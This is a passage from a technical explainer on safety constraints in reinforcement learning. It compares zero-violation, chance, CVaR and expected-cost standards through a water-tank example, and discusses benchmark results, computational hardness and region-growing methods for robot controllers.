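| Most scenarios | P(C > 0) ≤ ε | The tank's policy at H = 11 |
| The worst tenth | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ d | A robot that speeds for one step in every episode |
| The average | E[C] ≤ d | A robot with a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest |

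For the faulty pump, suppose the starting level is uniformly distributed between 4 and 6 and the horizon is ten steps. The pump follows its usual policy, except that at a level of exactly 5.5 it adds 1 unit instead of removing 0.5. If the tank starts at 5.5, three upward pushes take the water to 7.7, 7.9 and 8.1, and it overflows. But the probability of starting at exactly 5.5 is zero, and no other starting level leads to 5.5 later. The violation probability is therefore zero, even though the model contains a scenario with a violation.

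A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require a robot to stay in its safe set throughout an episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They used their method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but the experiments did not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

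*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the constraint on the whole episode with a limit on the average over time steps, which standard algorithms can handle. It notes that meeting the new limit is necessary but not sufficient for safety. A robot that takes exactly one unsafe step in every 100-step episode is safe in 99% of time steps but never completes a safe episode.

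A tighter limit on the average would be sufficient. The chance of any violation in an episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. If that number is at most 0.01, the violation probability is at most 1%. The reverse does not hold, because a policy that is unsafe for 50 steps in 1% of episodes also has a violation probability of 1% but averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that a suitable expected-cost constraint can imply the chance constraint without being equivalent to it.

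CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. For α = 0.1, it is the average of the worst tenth. Some papers use α for the share left out instead. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, averages over the worst 1 − α.

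The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at least the average over all episodes, so a policy that meets a CVaR₀.₁ limit also meets the same limit on its expected cost. A low violation probability does not ensure a low CVaR, because rare violations can be severe. If no episode can cost more than M and the violation probability ε is at most 0.1, CVaR₀.₁ can be as high as 10εM. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, M is 1,000. A violation probability of 1%, the level for which Curcio and colleagues test, then guarantees an expected cost of at most 10 but allows a CVaR of 100, four times the usual budget of 25. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25, the violation probability must be at most 0.25%.

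Another option is to limit the probability that the cost exceeds a positive budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does this using only the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost. If μ is below d, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

For the robot in the last row of the table, μ is 10 and σ² is 900, so the bound for d = 25 is 900/1,125 = 0.8, while the true probability is 0.1. This loose bound is useful because it still varies smoothly when violations are rare, whereas estimates that count violations or average the worst episodes become unreliable. It cannot help with a budget of zero, because the mean of a nonnegative cost is never below zero.

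A positive budget can also apply to each episode separately. One formulation in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the total cost of an episode to stay within a threshold with probability one. The policy may then need to take into account how much of the budget has been used, which is unnecessary when the budget is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that policies based only on the current state are inadequate for such problems, but that tracking the accumulated damage makes a sufficiently rich class of policies available.

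*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) enforces a budget while the policy runs. At each step, a filter divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and replaces any action whose estimated cost exceeds that share. On four simulated driving tasks, this reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The filter depends on an accurate cost estimate and an acceptable alternative action in every state.

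### An expected cost of zero

The loosest standard in the table becomes one of the strictest when its budget is zero. Suppose E[C] = 0 and C is never negative. For any a > 0, scenarios with C ≥ a contribute at least a × P(C ≥ a) to the expected cost, and the others cannot contribute a negative amount. Therefore

a × P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] = 0,

so P(C ≥ a) = 0 for every a > 0. Any positive cost is at least 1/n for some whole number n, which gives

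P(C > 0) ≤ P(C ≥ 1) + P(C ≥ 1/2) + P(C ≥ 1/3) + … = 0.

The violation cost is therefore zero with probability one. Conversely, a cost that is zero with probability one has an expected value of zero.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact in *SB-TRPO* to restate the problem of finding a policy that visits unsafe states with probability zero as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with an expected-cost budget of zero. Existing CMDP algorithms then apply, at least in principle.

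The equivalence fails for any positive budget. If a policy exceeds a limit by 0.001 in every scenario, its expected cost is 0.001 and its violation probability is 1. When the cost counts unsafe steps, a budget below 1 still limits the violation probability, because each violating episode has a cost of at least 1. An expected count of 0.01 then means a violation probability of at most 1%. A budget of 1 or more allows a violation in every episode.

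### From "almost every" to "every"

If the model contains finitely many scenarios, each with positive probability, "almost every" and "every" mean the same thing, because a violation in even one scenario would make the violation probability positive. This is why *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), which deals with finite sets of states and actions, can describe its probability-one constraint as "no trajectory can accumulate more than M units of damage".

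The same reasoning works without a fixed horizon when each step has finitely many possible outcomes. Any violation happens after finitely many steps, and the history up to that point has positive probability.

With infinitely many scenarios, an assumption of continuity can replace the assumption of finiteness. The support of the environment model is the set of scenarios whose every neighborhood has positive probability. Suppose the violation cost is a continuous function of the starting state and the disturbances. If the cost is positive in one scenario of the support, it is also positive in all sufficiently close scenarios, which together have positive probability. So if the violation probability is zero, no scenario in the support contains a violation.

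This argument does not apply to the faulty pump because the pump's action jumps at a level of 5.5. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, so they cannot have this kind of fault. But the system they control may also contain jumps, such as a relay that switches at a certain temperature or a foot that just catches the edge of a step.

A fault that has probability zero in a continuous model can be common in practice, because real instruments round their readings and the model leaves out the rounding. If the pump's gauge displays one decimal place, about one start in twenty produces a reading of 5.5, and the fault occurs.

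### Disturbances without a bound

The zero-violation standard needs a clear definition of which scenarios are possible. Curcio and colleagues use "every" to mean every scenario "entailed" by the environment model. For the tank's pushes, these are all the sequences with positive probability. A continuous disturbance takes any particular value with probability zero, so the natural choice there is the support of its distribution.

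The support of a normal, or Gaussian, distribution is the whole real line, so very large values are extremely improbable but still possible. Suppose the tank's disturbances are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The pump can remove only 1 unit per step, so a single disturbance of more than 7 units pushes the water over the limit from any level between 2 and 8. No policy can prevent this, so no policy can meet the zero-violation standard.

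The noise that Curcio and colleagues add to their simulated robots is also normally distributed. They multiply each sensor reading by 1 + w, so the result is zero at w = −1 and has the wrong sign at w = −2.

The noisy tasks add noise to each motor command and then clip the result to the permitted range. Clipping doesn't limit the noise itself. Its standard deviation is 1% of the range, so an error of 100 standard deviations can turn full power in one direction into full power in the other. The probability of such an error is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, but "every scenario", taken literally, includes those in which it happens at every step and the motors receive arbitrary commands. No policy could keep a walking robot upright in all of them, so the verified results for the noisy tasks can only be about the probability of a violation.

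The tasks without added noise may not have bounded scenarios either. Curcio and colleagues use Gymnasium's default starting states, which its maintainer, the Farama Foundation, describes as a fixed state plus Gaussian noise. If that is right, a robot could in principle start in any position, including on its back.

The remedy is to bound the noise in the model. If the tank's normally distributed disturbances are cut off at five standard deviations, they are at most 1.0 in either direction, and the policy keeps the level between 4 and 6 forever. Under the original, unbounded noise, a disturbance lies more than five standard deviations from its mean with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 steps is at most 0.00057, and the tank can overflow only if it happens. A policy that is safe in every scenario of the bounded model therefore has at most a 0.00057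 chance of violating a constraint over 1,000 steps of the unbounded one.

The cutoff has to be wider when there are more noisy signals. With 100 sensors and 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives 0.057 at five standard deviations and 0.0002 at six. Widening the cutoff strengthens the statistical conclusion but makes the policy's task harder.

### An adversary who reacts

An attacker could observe the system and choose each disturbance in response, like Nature in the game that Bertsekas and Rhodes described. As in that game, doing so doesn't help against a fixed deterministic policy.

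To prove this, let the attacker use any rule σ that chooses w(t) from everything that has happened so far:

1. From a starting state x₀, the policy π, the system φ and the rule σ together produce one trajectory. Write down the disturbances that σ chooses along the way and call this sequence w*.
2. Start again from x₀, but apply w* as a fixed sequence. The first state is the same, so the policy takes the same action, and the same disturbance leads to the same next state. Repeating the argument step by step gives the same trajectory.
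3. The violation cost under the reactive attacker is therefore C(π, x₀, w*, H), which is no greater than the cost of the worst fixed sequence.

An attacker can also ignore what happens and play any fixed sequence, so the worst case is the same whether the attacker reacts to events or not. Choosing at random does no better, because any random choices still produce one of the same sequences. The argument requires only that w* belong to the environment model, so if the model allows at most three pushes in a row, the attacker must obey that limit too.

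With a randomized policy, the probability of a violation can depend on whether the disturbance is chosen before or after the policy's random choice. Suppose a drone tosses a coin to decide whether to pass a tower on the left or the right, and a gust can strike only one side. The gust hits the drone half the time if its side is chosen before the toss, but every time if its side is chosen to match the result. The policy is unsafe under the zero-violation standard in both cases, provided the coin toss is part of the scenario, because a single combination of toss and gust that causes a violation is enough.

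The equality also depends on choosing the policy before the scenario, so that one policy must work for every scenario. If the tank starts at 5 and we know in advance that eleven upward pushes are coming, we can have the pump remove 1 unit at every step, and the level finishes at 7.2. The usual policy removes nothing at the first step, because the level is already on target, and the tank overflows at the eleventh. Finding a good response to each scenario separately is therefore easier than finding one policy for all of them.

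### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst tenth

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far the cost of a policy's worst episodes can exceed its average cost. They tested five standard algorithms, all designed to limit the expected cost, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot navigates among hazards. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget was 25. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and calculated the average cost over all 100 and over the ten with the highest costs. They call a policy tail-safe if the second average, their estimate of CVaR₀.₁, is at most 25.

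| Algorithm | Task | Reward | Average cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
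| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No entry is tail-safe, because the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO kept its average cost within the budget of 25, and its low reward means it accomplished little of the task. Its worst episodes still cost 139 on average. Each row combines one to four training runs, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

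Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce the tail with stricter training methods, in 38 runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They tested four approaches:

- predicting which states can still lead to a safe continuation, and pursuing reward only there;
- including the remaining budget in the policy's input, and penalizing the policy once it overspends;
- increasing the penalty for unsafe steps in response to the worst recent episodes;
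- predicting the distribution of future costs for each state and action, and penalizing its upper tail.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, it stayed between 200 and 420 for the two approaches tested there. Low reward is therefore not evidence that a robot is being cautious, since it can earn almost no reward and still spend hundreds of steps in hazards.

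The results were much better on locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with OQ-SAC, an algorithm that penalizes predicted tail costs and explores optimistically. On HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, every training run produced a tail-safe policy. On Walker2d, four of five runs did, and the fifth had a worst-tenth cost of 28.3. On four navigation tasks, none of the algorithm's average results was tail-safe.

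Getting tail-safe policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper did not require the special algorithm. Removing either its tail penalty or its optimistic exploration still produced them. Training SAC-Lagrangian with an expected-cost limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25 did too, though Tetteh and Fleming tried these lower limits with only one random seed.

Their explanation is that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. For the locomotion policies they examined most closely, at least 99.5% of episodes were within the budget, with high rewards. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were within the budget and had high rewards. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. Varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1 did not settle the question, because no setting produced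 a tail-safe policy.

In that experiment, violations with two hazards were rare but severe, since 94% of episodes stayed within the budget but the worst tenth had an average cost of 116.2. OQ-SAC's Ant policies, by contrast, had frequent but mild violations. They were tail-safe, with an average cost of 0.9 both overall and in the worst tenth. The two averages can be this close only if most episodes had violations, so these policies would fail any strict limit on the violation probability. OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah policies came closest to the zero-violation standard, with no violations in 300 test episodes.

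### Another meaning of "zero constraint violation"

The phrase "zero constraint violation" has a different meaning in learning theory. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that does not know its environment and tries a new policy πₖ in each of K episodes. Zero constraint violation means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these policies has an expected cost within the limit τ:

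P(E[C(πₖ)] ≤ τ for all k = 1, …, K) ≥ 1 − δ

Here C(πₖ) is the total cost of an episode under πₖ. The expectation is the average of that cost for each policy, and the probability is over what the learner happens to observe.

| | Zero-violation standard | Zero constraint violation in learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which policies? | The finished policy | Every policy the learner tries |
| What is the limit? | A cost of zero in each scenario | An expected cost of at most τ |
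| Are exceptions possible? | No | Yes, with probability at most δ |

With τ = 25, a learner has zero constraint violation in this sense even if all its policies spend 20 steps of each episode in a hazard. Conversely, a policy can meet the zero-violation standard after many violations during training.

Liu and colleagues' method needs a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below τ. The learner uses this policy until it has enough data to identify others that are safe even under pessimistic cost estimates. If τ were zero, no policy could meet this requirement, since costs are nonnegative. Even when τ is positive, their bound on the reward lost during learning grows without limit as c⁰ approaches τ, because it contains the factor 1/(τ − c⁰).

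They also consider a learner that knows such a policy exists but not which one it is. For this case, they bound the total violation

max{0, Σ (E[C(πₖ)] − τ)}

over all K episodes. The maximum with zero is outside the sum, so a cautious policy in one episode can compensate for a dangerous one in another. Clipping each episode's excess before adding would rule this out.

The theoretical meaning is still in use. The algorithms in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) guarantee zero constraint violation for every policy the learner runs, under limits on the cost of either a whole episode or a single step. Even the single-step limit applies to expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes its guarantee more explicitly as "expected-cost safety throughout learning". Its analysis assumes Gaussian noise,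 which would usually make a guarantee about every trajectory impossible.

These guarantees are valuable when learning happens on a real machine, because they apply even when the learner has the least information. But "zero violation" in a paper's title can refer to different quantities, so readers need to check which one is zero.

### The case for allowing no violations

Wagner and colleagues argue that there is no meaningful acceptable amount of violation when any violation is a catastrophe, such as a robot striking a person. In their view, using a positive budget confuses the problem's specification with an algorithm setting. The designer wants no collisions but sets the budget to 25 because training works better that way, and the number then appears to be part of the safety requirement.

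They tested the effect of such a budget by retraining existing algorithms with a limit of 15 instead of 0. On the easier tasks, the policies became less safe, in line with the new limit, without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly declined. This is evidence against treating the budget as a harmless tuning parameter, although they tested only one alternative value on one family of benchmarks.

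Averages also hide how violations are distributed over time. Tomashevskiy points out that a policy can stay within its budget in expectation and still behave unsafely in short bursts, any one of which may cause a failure.

Requiring a small probability of violation does not limit how severe the remaining failures are or determine which scenarios they occur in. Training under this constraint favors policies that fail where failing earns the most reward. If driving fast past a school earns a large reward and children rarely run into the road, the policy may fail in exactly the scenarios where one does.

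A low violation probability does not protect against an attacker either. Someone who controls the tank's inflow can produce eleven pushes in a row, so the figure of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which assumes random pushes, does not apply. The zero-violation standard does cover this case, because even an attacker who reacts to the policy's actions can do no more harm than the worst scenario in the model.

Finally, the strict standard does not require accurate probabilities. Suppose wet weather comes in spells, so each push is followed by another in the same direction with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. The chance of eleven pushes in one direction is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7%. The policy is still unsafe under the strict standard because the set of possible sequences has not changed.

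### The case for tolerances

Some costs, such as resource consumption and wear and tear, are not failures, and Wagner and colleagues accept expected-cost limits for them. Their example is a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. This supports a limit on energy use, but not necessarily an average one, because a robot that stays within its battery's capacity on average can still be stranded on some missions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar case, an electric car that must reach a charging station on the energy it has. In both cases, the natural requirement is that total consumption stay within the limit on every trip. The zero-violation standard can express this if the state records the energy used so far. An average limit suits wear better, since maintenance costs accumulate over many missions.

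Costs can also serve as warnings. In the 2026 paper on robot navigation mentioned above, the robot incurs a cost when it comes within a set distance of an obstacle, and coming within a second, smaller distance counts as a collision and ends the episode. A positive budget allows some close approaches, which help the policy learn before it hits anything. In such a task, the strict standard makes sense for the collision distance but would be needlessly severe for the warning distance.

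Another objection is that the strict standard makes policies too conservative. If a pedestrian may step out from behind any parked car, a driver who must avoid a collision in every scenario has to pass every parked car very slowly. The worst scenario determines the speed, however improbable it is. No policy meets the standard for the tank at H = 11, so a policy that fails once in 60 million years and one that fails every day are both classified as unsafe.

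The standard is also hard to verify. According to Curcio and colleagues, even whether a safe policy exists is undecidable for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty, so no algorithm can answer the question in all cases. Random testing cannot confirm that a policy is safe in every scenario either. For the tank at H = 11, finding the first failure would take 50 billion random episodes on average. Curcio and colleagues therefore treat safety in every scenario as an ideal and certify a violation probability instead.

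The objection that the definition is too conservative has the best answer, because the engineer can put the tolerance in the environment model instead of the standard. If the engineer excludes sequences with more than three pushes in a row in the same direction, the tank's policy is safe at every horizon. Under the original probabilities, the excluded sequences have a total probability of at most 0.0016 over eleven steps, since a run of four pushes can begin at any of eight steps and go in either direction. The engineer then has to argue that such runs are impossible or harmless. Allowing a violation probability of up to 0.0016 would tolerate just as much, but which scenarios fail would then depend on the training algorithm.

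## When no policy can be safe in every scenario

No policy can keep the tank within its limits in every scenario for eleven steps. The backward calculation of safe levels already showed this, and a direct argument shows why. If the level is 5 or higher after the pump's first action, an upward disturbance takes it to at least 6.2. If the level is below 5, a downward disturbance takes it below 3.8. Either way, the first disturbance can leave the level at least 1.2 from the middle. Ten more disturbances in the same direction then add at least 0.2 each, because the pump can undo only 1.0 of every 1.2. The level ends at least 1.2 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.2 from the middle, and the limits allow only 3.

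The argument assumes only that the policy acts before it knows the next push. Longer training, a larger network or a memory of past weather would therefore make no difference. Let p be the pump's capacity, d the size of a push and L the distance from the middle to either limit. If the pump can bring every starting level to the middle in one step, a safe policy exists exactly when

d + (H − 1) × max{0, d − p} ≤ L

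For the tank, this is 1.2 + 0.2(H − 1) ≤ 3, which holds up to H = 10.

### Four remedies

An engineer can change the pump, the limits, the horizon or the set of scenarios:

| What changes | Enough for eleven steps | Enough for every horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Pump capacity, now 1 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Limits, now 2 and 8 | 1.8 and 8.2 | No finite limits |
| Horizon | Not applicable: only ten steps are possible | Not applicable |
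| Longest run of pushes in one direction, now unlimited | Ten | Five |

A stronger pump costs more money and uses more energy but does not change the safety requirement. With a capacity of 1.2, the pump can return the water to exactly 5 from any level between 3.8 and 6.2. The next disturbance moves the level by at most 1.2, so that range is an invariant set and the guarantee is permanent.

Widening the limits helps much less. Each extra step in the horizon requires another 0.2 on both sides, so a horizon of 1,000 steps would need limits 201 units from the middle. If the tank overflows at 8, raising the limit in the constraint to 8.2 does not prevent an overflow. The change is reasonable only if the old limit included a margin that the engineer is willing to give up.

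A policy can meet the standard over a horizon of ten steps, but the guarantee doesn't cover the eleventh, when the water may already be at 8.0. This is acceptable if something then restores the water level. Suppose two calm steps always follow ten stormy ones. In those two steps the pump can move the water by 2 units, which brings any level between 2 and 8 back to between 4 and 6, and the ten-step guarantee starts again.

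The fourth remedy, using a smaller set of scenarios, depends on a claim about the world. If a storm can push the water in one direction for at most five steps in a row, one calm step is enough for the pump to catch up. If it can do so for six, the disturbances can add 7.2 units in seven steps while the pump removes only 7, so the level can rise from one storm to the next.

For H = 11, deleting the two constant sequences would be enough. But if the engineer could delete scenarios merely because the policy fails in them, every policy would count as safe. The engineer needs a reason for the deletion that does not depend on the policy, such as an upstream valve that closes after five hours of inflow.

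A scenario can be impossible to handle safely on its own or only in combination with others. From a start at 6, eleven upward pushes take the water to 8.2 even if the pump removes 1 unit at every step, so no sequence of commands prevents an overflow. If the model allowed only starts between 4.2 and 5.8, every scenario would have its own solution, but there would still be no safe policy, because the first command can't depend on which pushes come later.

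### How the hardest scenario sets the guaranteed reward

When a safe policy exists, the hardest scenario also determines γ, the guaranteed minimum reward. At H = 10, no policy can guarantee more than the usual policy's −21, by the same argument about repeated pushes.

The usual policy's average total reward over random scenarios is about −2.7, but the average does not affect its rank. A policy with a worst total of −20 and an average of −15 would rank higher, if one existed. Two policies with the same worst total rank equally, even if one does better in every other scenario.

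Removing scenarios never lowers the best achievable minimum. If at most three pushes in a row can come from the same direction, the usual policy's worst ten-step sequence is three up, one down, two up, one down and three up, with a total reward of −12.4. This raises the guaranteed total reward by 8.6, even though the excluded sequences have a combined probability of at most 0.0014.

Curcio and colleagues use this fact to interpret their statistical results. A policy can pass their test while failing in a small share of scenarios, so it has fewer conditions to meet than a truly safe policy. The best reward bound under the test is therefore at least as high as the best bound that holds in every scenario, which makes it an optimistic estimate of what a truly safe policy could guarantee.

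Adding scenarios has the opposite effect. When Curcio and colleagues added noise to the sensors and motors of their simulated robots and trained new policies, the verified minimum fell on all four of the main walking and running tasks:

| Task | Without noise | With noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | −10% |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | −11% |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | −27% |
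| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | −13% |

On two of the tasks with a speed limit, the minimum rose slightly instead, from 1,574 to 1,644 for the Hopper and from 6,288 to 6,336 for the Humanoid. Noise cannot make the problem easier, so training without noise probably did not find the best policy.

### How hard it is to find out

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to determine whether the tank has a safe policy. Curcio and colleagues state, without proof, that this question is undecidable for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty. Some systems of this kind are still easy, including the tank, which has a continuous range of starting levels. But a general method may keep finding new failures forever, so Curcio and colleagues stop their search after a fixed amount of computing. If the search has not found a safe policy by then, one may still exist.

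With finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and a clock as part of the state, working backwards from the horizon always gives an answer. The calculation goes through every combination of state, action and disturbance once per time step, so the amount of computation grows with the number of combinations. Twelve numbers describe a quadrotor's state, and rounding each to one of ten values already gives 10¹² states.

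A limit on an accumulated cost adds another difficulty. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with finitely many states and actions in which the running total of costs must never exceed a budget B:

P(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k = 1, …, H) = 1

A car, for example, must not run out of fuel at any point on its route, whatever its average consumption. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward under such a constraint is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions, and costs and rewards that are fixed whole numbers. Algorithms can solve this problem, but none is known to be fast in every case.

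The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. At each step the policy takes an item or skips it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost and the bag's capacity is the budget. Suppose the capacity is 10, and the items arrive with weights of 6, 5 and 5 and values of 7, 5 and 5. Taking the first item earns 7 and leaves no room for the others, while skipping it allows a total of 10, so the best first action depends on the items that come later.

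McMahan and Zhu prove that with two or more constraints, finding any policy that respects the budgets is NP-hard, even if its reward doesn't matter. An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a policy must put each weight in a list on the left or right pan of a scale, and neither pan may hold more than half the total. A policy that meets both limits exists exactly when the weights can be split into two groups of equal total weight, and finding such a split is a classic NP-hard problem.

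These hardness results do not apply directly to a budget of zero. If costs are also never negative, the policy does not need to track a running total, and in a finite model, working backwards finds the actions to avoid in time proportional to the number of combinations at each step. The problem becomes hard again when the state has to include a total, as it does for a tank whose pump may move at most E units of water, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon.

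McMahan and Zhu give two ways to avoid this difficulty. If the costs have few digits, only a limited number of totals can occur, and an exact algorithm runs in polynomial time. Otherwise, as long as no single cost is too large, their approximate algorithm matches the best reward but may exceed the budget B slightly, reaching B + ε or B(1 + ε). The second bound allows no excess when B is zero.

They also show that the best achievable reward can jump when a cost or a budget changes slightly. The tank behaves similarly. At H = 11, a safe policy exists with a pump capacity of 1.02 but not with 1.019. A designer who relies on a result this close to the threshold needs to know the pump's capacity very accurately.

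### Growing a region in which a policy is safe

A designer can enlarge the set of scenarios step by step instead of asking whether a safe policy exists for a fixed set. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo do this with the starting states and leave the disturbances unchanged. Their method would not help the tank at H = 11, where every starting level fails. It suits systems that are easy to control near their target and harder to control far from it.

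The first system is a cart-pole, a cart that must keep a pole upright while moving along a rail. The cart must stay within 0.35 meters of the center and the pole within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of vertical, and both have speed limits. The second is the quadrotor, which must fly to a given point and hover there within limits on its position, speed, tilt and rotation.

The search begins with a region that a Lyapunov function certifies. This is a function of the state that, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction, decreases at every step. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo use an approximate linear model of each machine and a linear controller, a = Fs, where s is the deviation from the target. They then compute the controller F together with a matrix P such that

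V(s) = sᵀPs

decreases along every trajectory of the model. States with V(s) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. Since V decreases, a trajectory that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside. With a single number s that follows s(t+1) = 0.8s, for example, the function V(s) = s²/9 shrinks to 64% of its value at each step, so a state that starts within 3 of the target remains within 3. The calculation also ensures that the whole ellipsoid respects the limits on states and actions. This certificate is a mathematical proof for the linear model, but it ignores nonlinear effects and disturbances.

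A neural policy then has to master this region and pass a sampling test. If it does, the method enlarges the region one axis at a time:

1. Stretch the ellipsoid along one of its axes.
2. Retrain the current policy on the larger region and repeat the sampling test.
3. If the policy passes, keep the larger region and go on to the next axis.
4. If no policy passes, restore the previous policy and leave that axis at its last successful length.

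The search ends when it can't stretch any axis further. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the certified one for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. Much of this difference comes from the number of dimensions, which is four for the cart-pole and twelve for the quadrotor. If the figures are ratios of volume, the axes grew by an average factor of about 1.57 in both cases.

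A failed stage does not prove that the larger region is impossible, since training may have missed a suitable policy. The result also depends on the step size. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo warn that large steps may discard directions in which the region could have grown, while small ones require more stages.

They compared their method, Curr-ES, with four versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Curr-ES-R is a variant of their method that adds noise to the sensors and motors during training. The table gives each policy's estimated violation probability:

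| Method | Cart-pole, original region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Curr-ES-R | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC-Lyapunov | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC-Residual | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

An entry of 0% means that the test found no violation. With 99% confidence, the true probability of a violation is at most 1%. For the quadrotor, the original region makes up only about 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a policy could fail everywhere in the original region and still be within the 1% limit for the enlarged region. The separate tests on the original region are therefore important.

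All the SAC versions reached similar average rewards during training, but their worst results were very poor. On the enlarged quadrotor region, the lowest test rewards for the SAC versions ranged from 5.50 to 124.73, while Curr-ES had a verified minimum of 459.86. The comparison favors Curr-ES in one respect, because only Curr-ES retrained its policies on the failures the test found.

The hardware trials included both Curr-ES policies and the certified linear controller, but none of the SAC policies, because these had failed the sampling test. A high-power fan supplied the disturbance. On the cart-pole, each trial lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and the table shows how many steps the cart took to settle with the fan on:

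| Starting distance from target | Linear controller | Curr-ES | Curr-ES-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

Only the policy trained with noise settled quickly every time. The plain Curr-ES policy did slightly better than the linear controller from the two shorter distances but much worse from the longest.

The quadrotor had to fly through a series of points in an indoor cage. The linear controller failed when the fan was on. Curr-ES-R flew most smoothly and had the smallest average error. Plain Curr-ES finished sooner but strayed further from the path.

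Curcio, Cao and Caccamo also tested policies from the first stage, before the region had grown. On the real cart-pole, the plain version could not stabilize the pole, and the noise-trained version succeeded but was less steady than the final noise-trained policy. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed the course in a detailed simulator. The researchers conclude that a larger verified region is essential for successful deployment. But the final policies had also trained for longer, so these trials do not separate the effect of region size from that of extra training.

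On 1,000 processor cores, Curr-ES took 2.46 hours for the cart-pole and 14.33 hours for the quadrotor, while Curr-ES-R took 1.53 and 31.54 hours. The SAC policies took about 4 and 10 hours on a single, faster core. Without noise, the quadrotor's region therefore took roughly 1,400 times as many core-hours as a SAC policy, and with noise it took roughly 3,200 times as many.

### Which driving scenarios count

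Road traffic contains scenarios in which no driver could avoid a collision, so rules for automated driving have to limit what a vehicle must handle. One limit is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designs the system to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. It restricts the scenarios much like the environment model does, but a vehicle can partly enforce it, for example by not setting off in fog, while nobody can forbid a sixth push on the tank. If fog appears during the journey, the car still has to stop safely, so its scenarios must include leaving the domain.

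UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, requires a system to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Deciding which collisions are foreseeable is similar to the engineer's decision about how long a storm can last. The zero-violation standard has no counterpart to "preventable". The regulation does not count an unavoidable crash against the system, but under the zero-violation standard one such crash in the model makes every policy unsafe, so the engineer has to exclude it openly.

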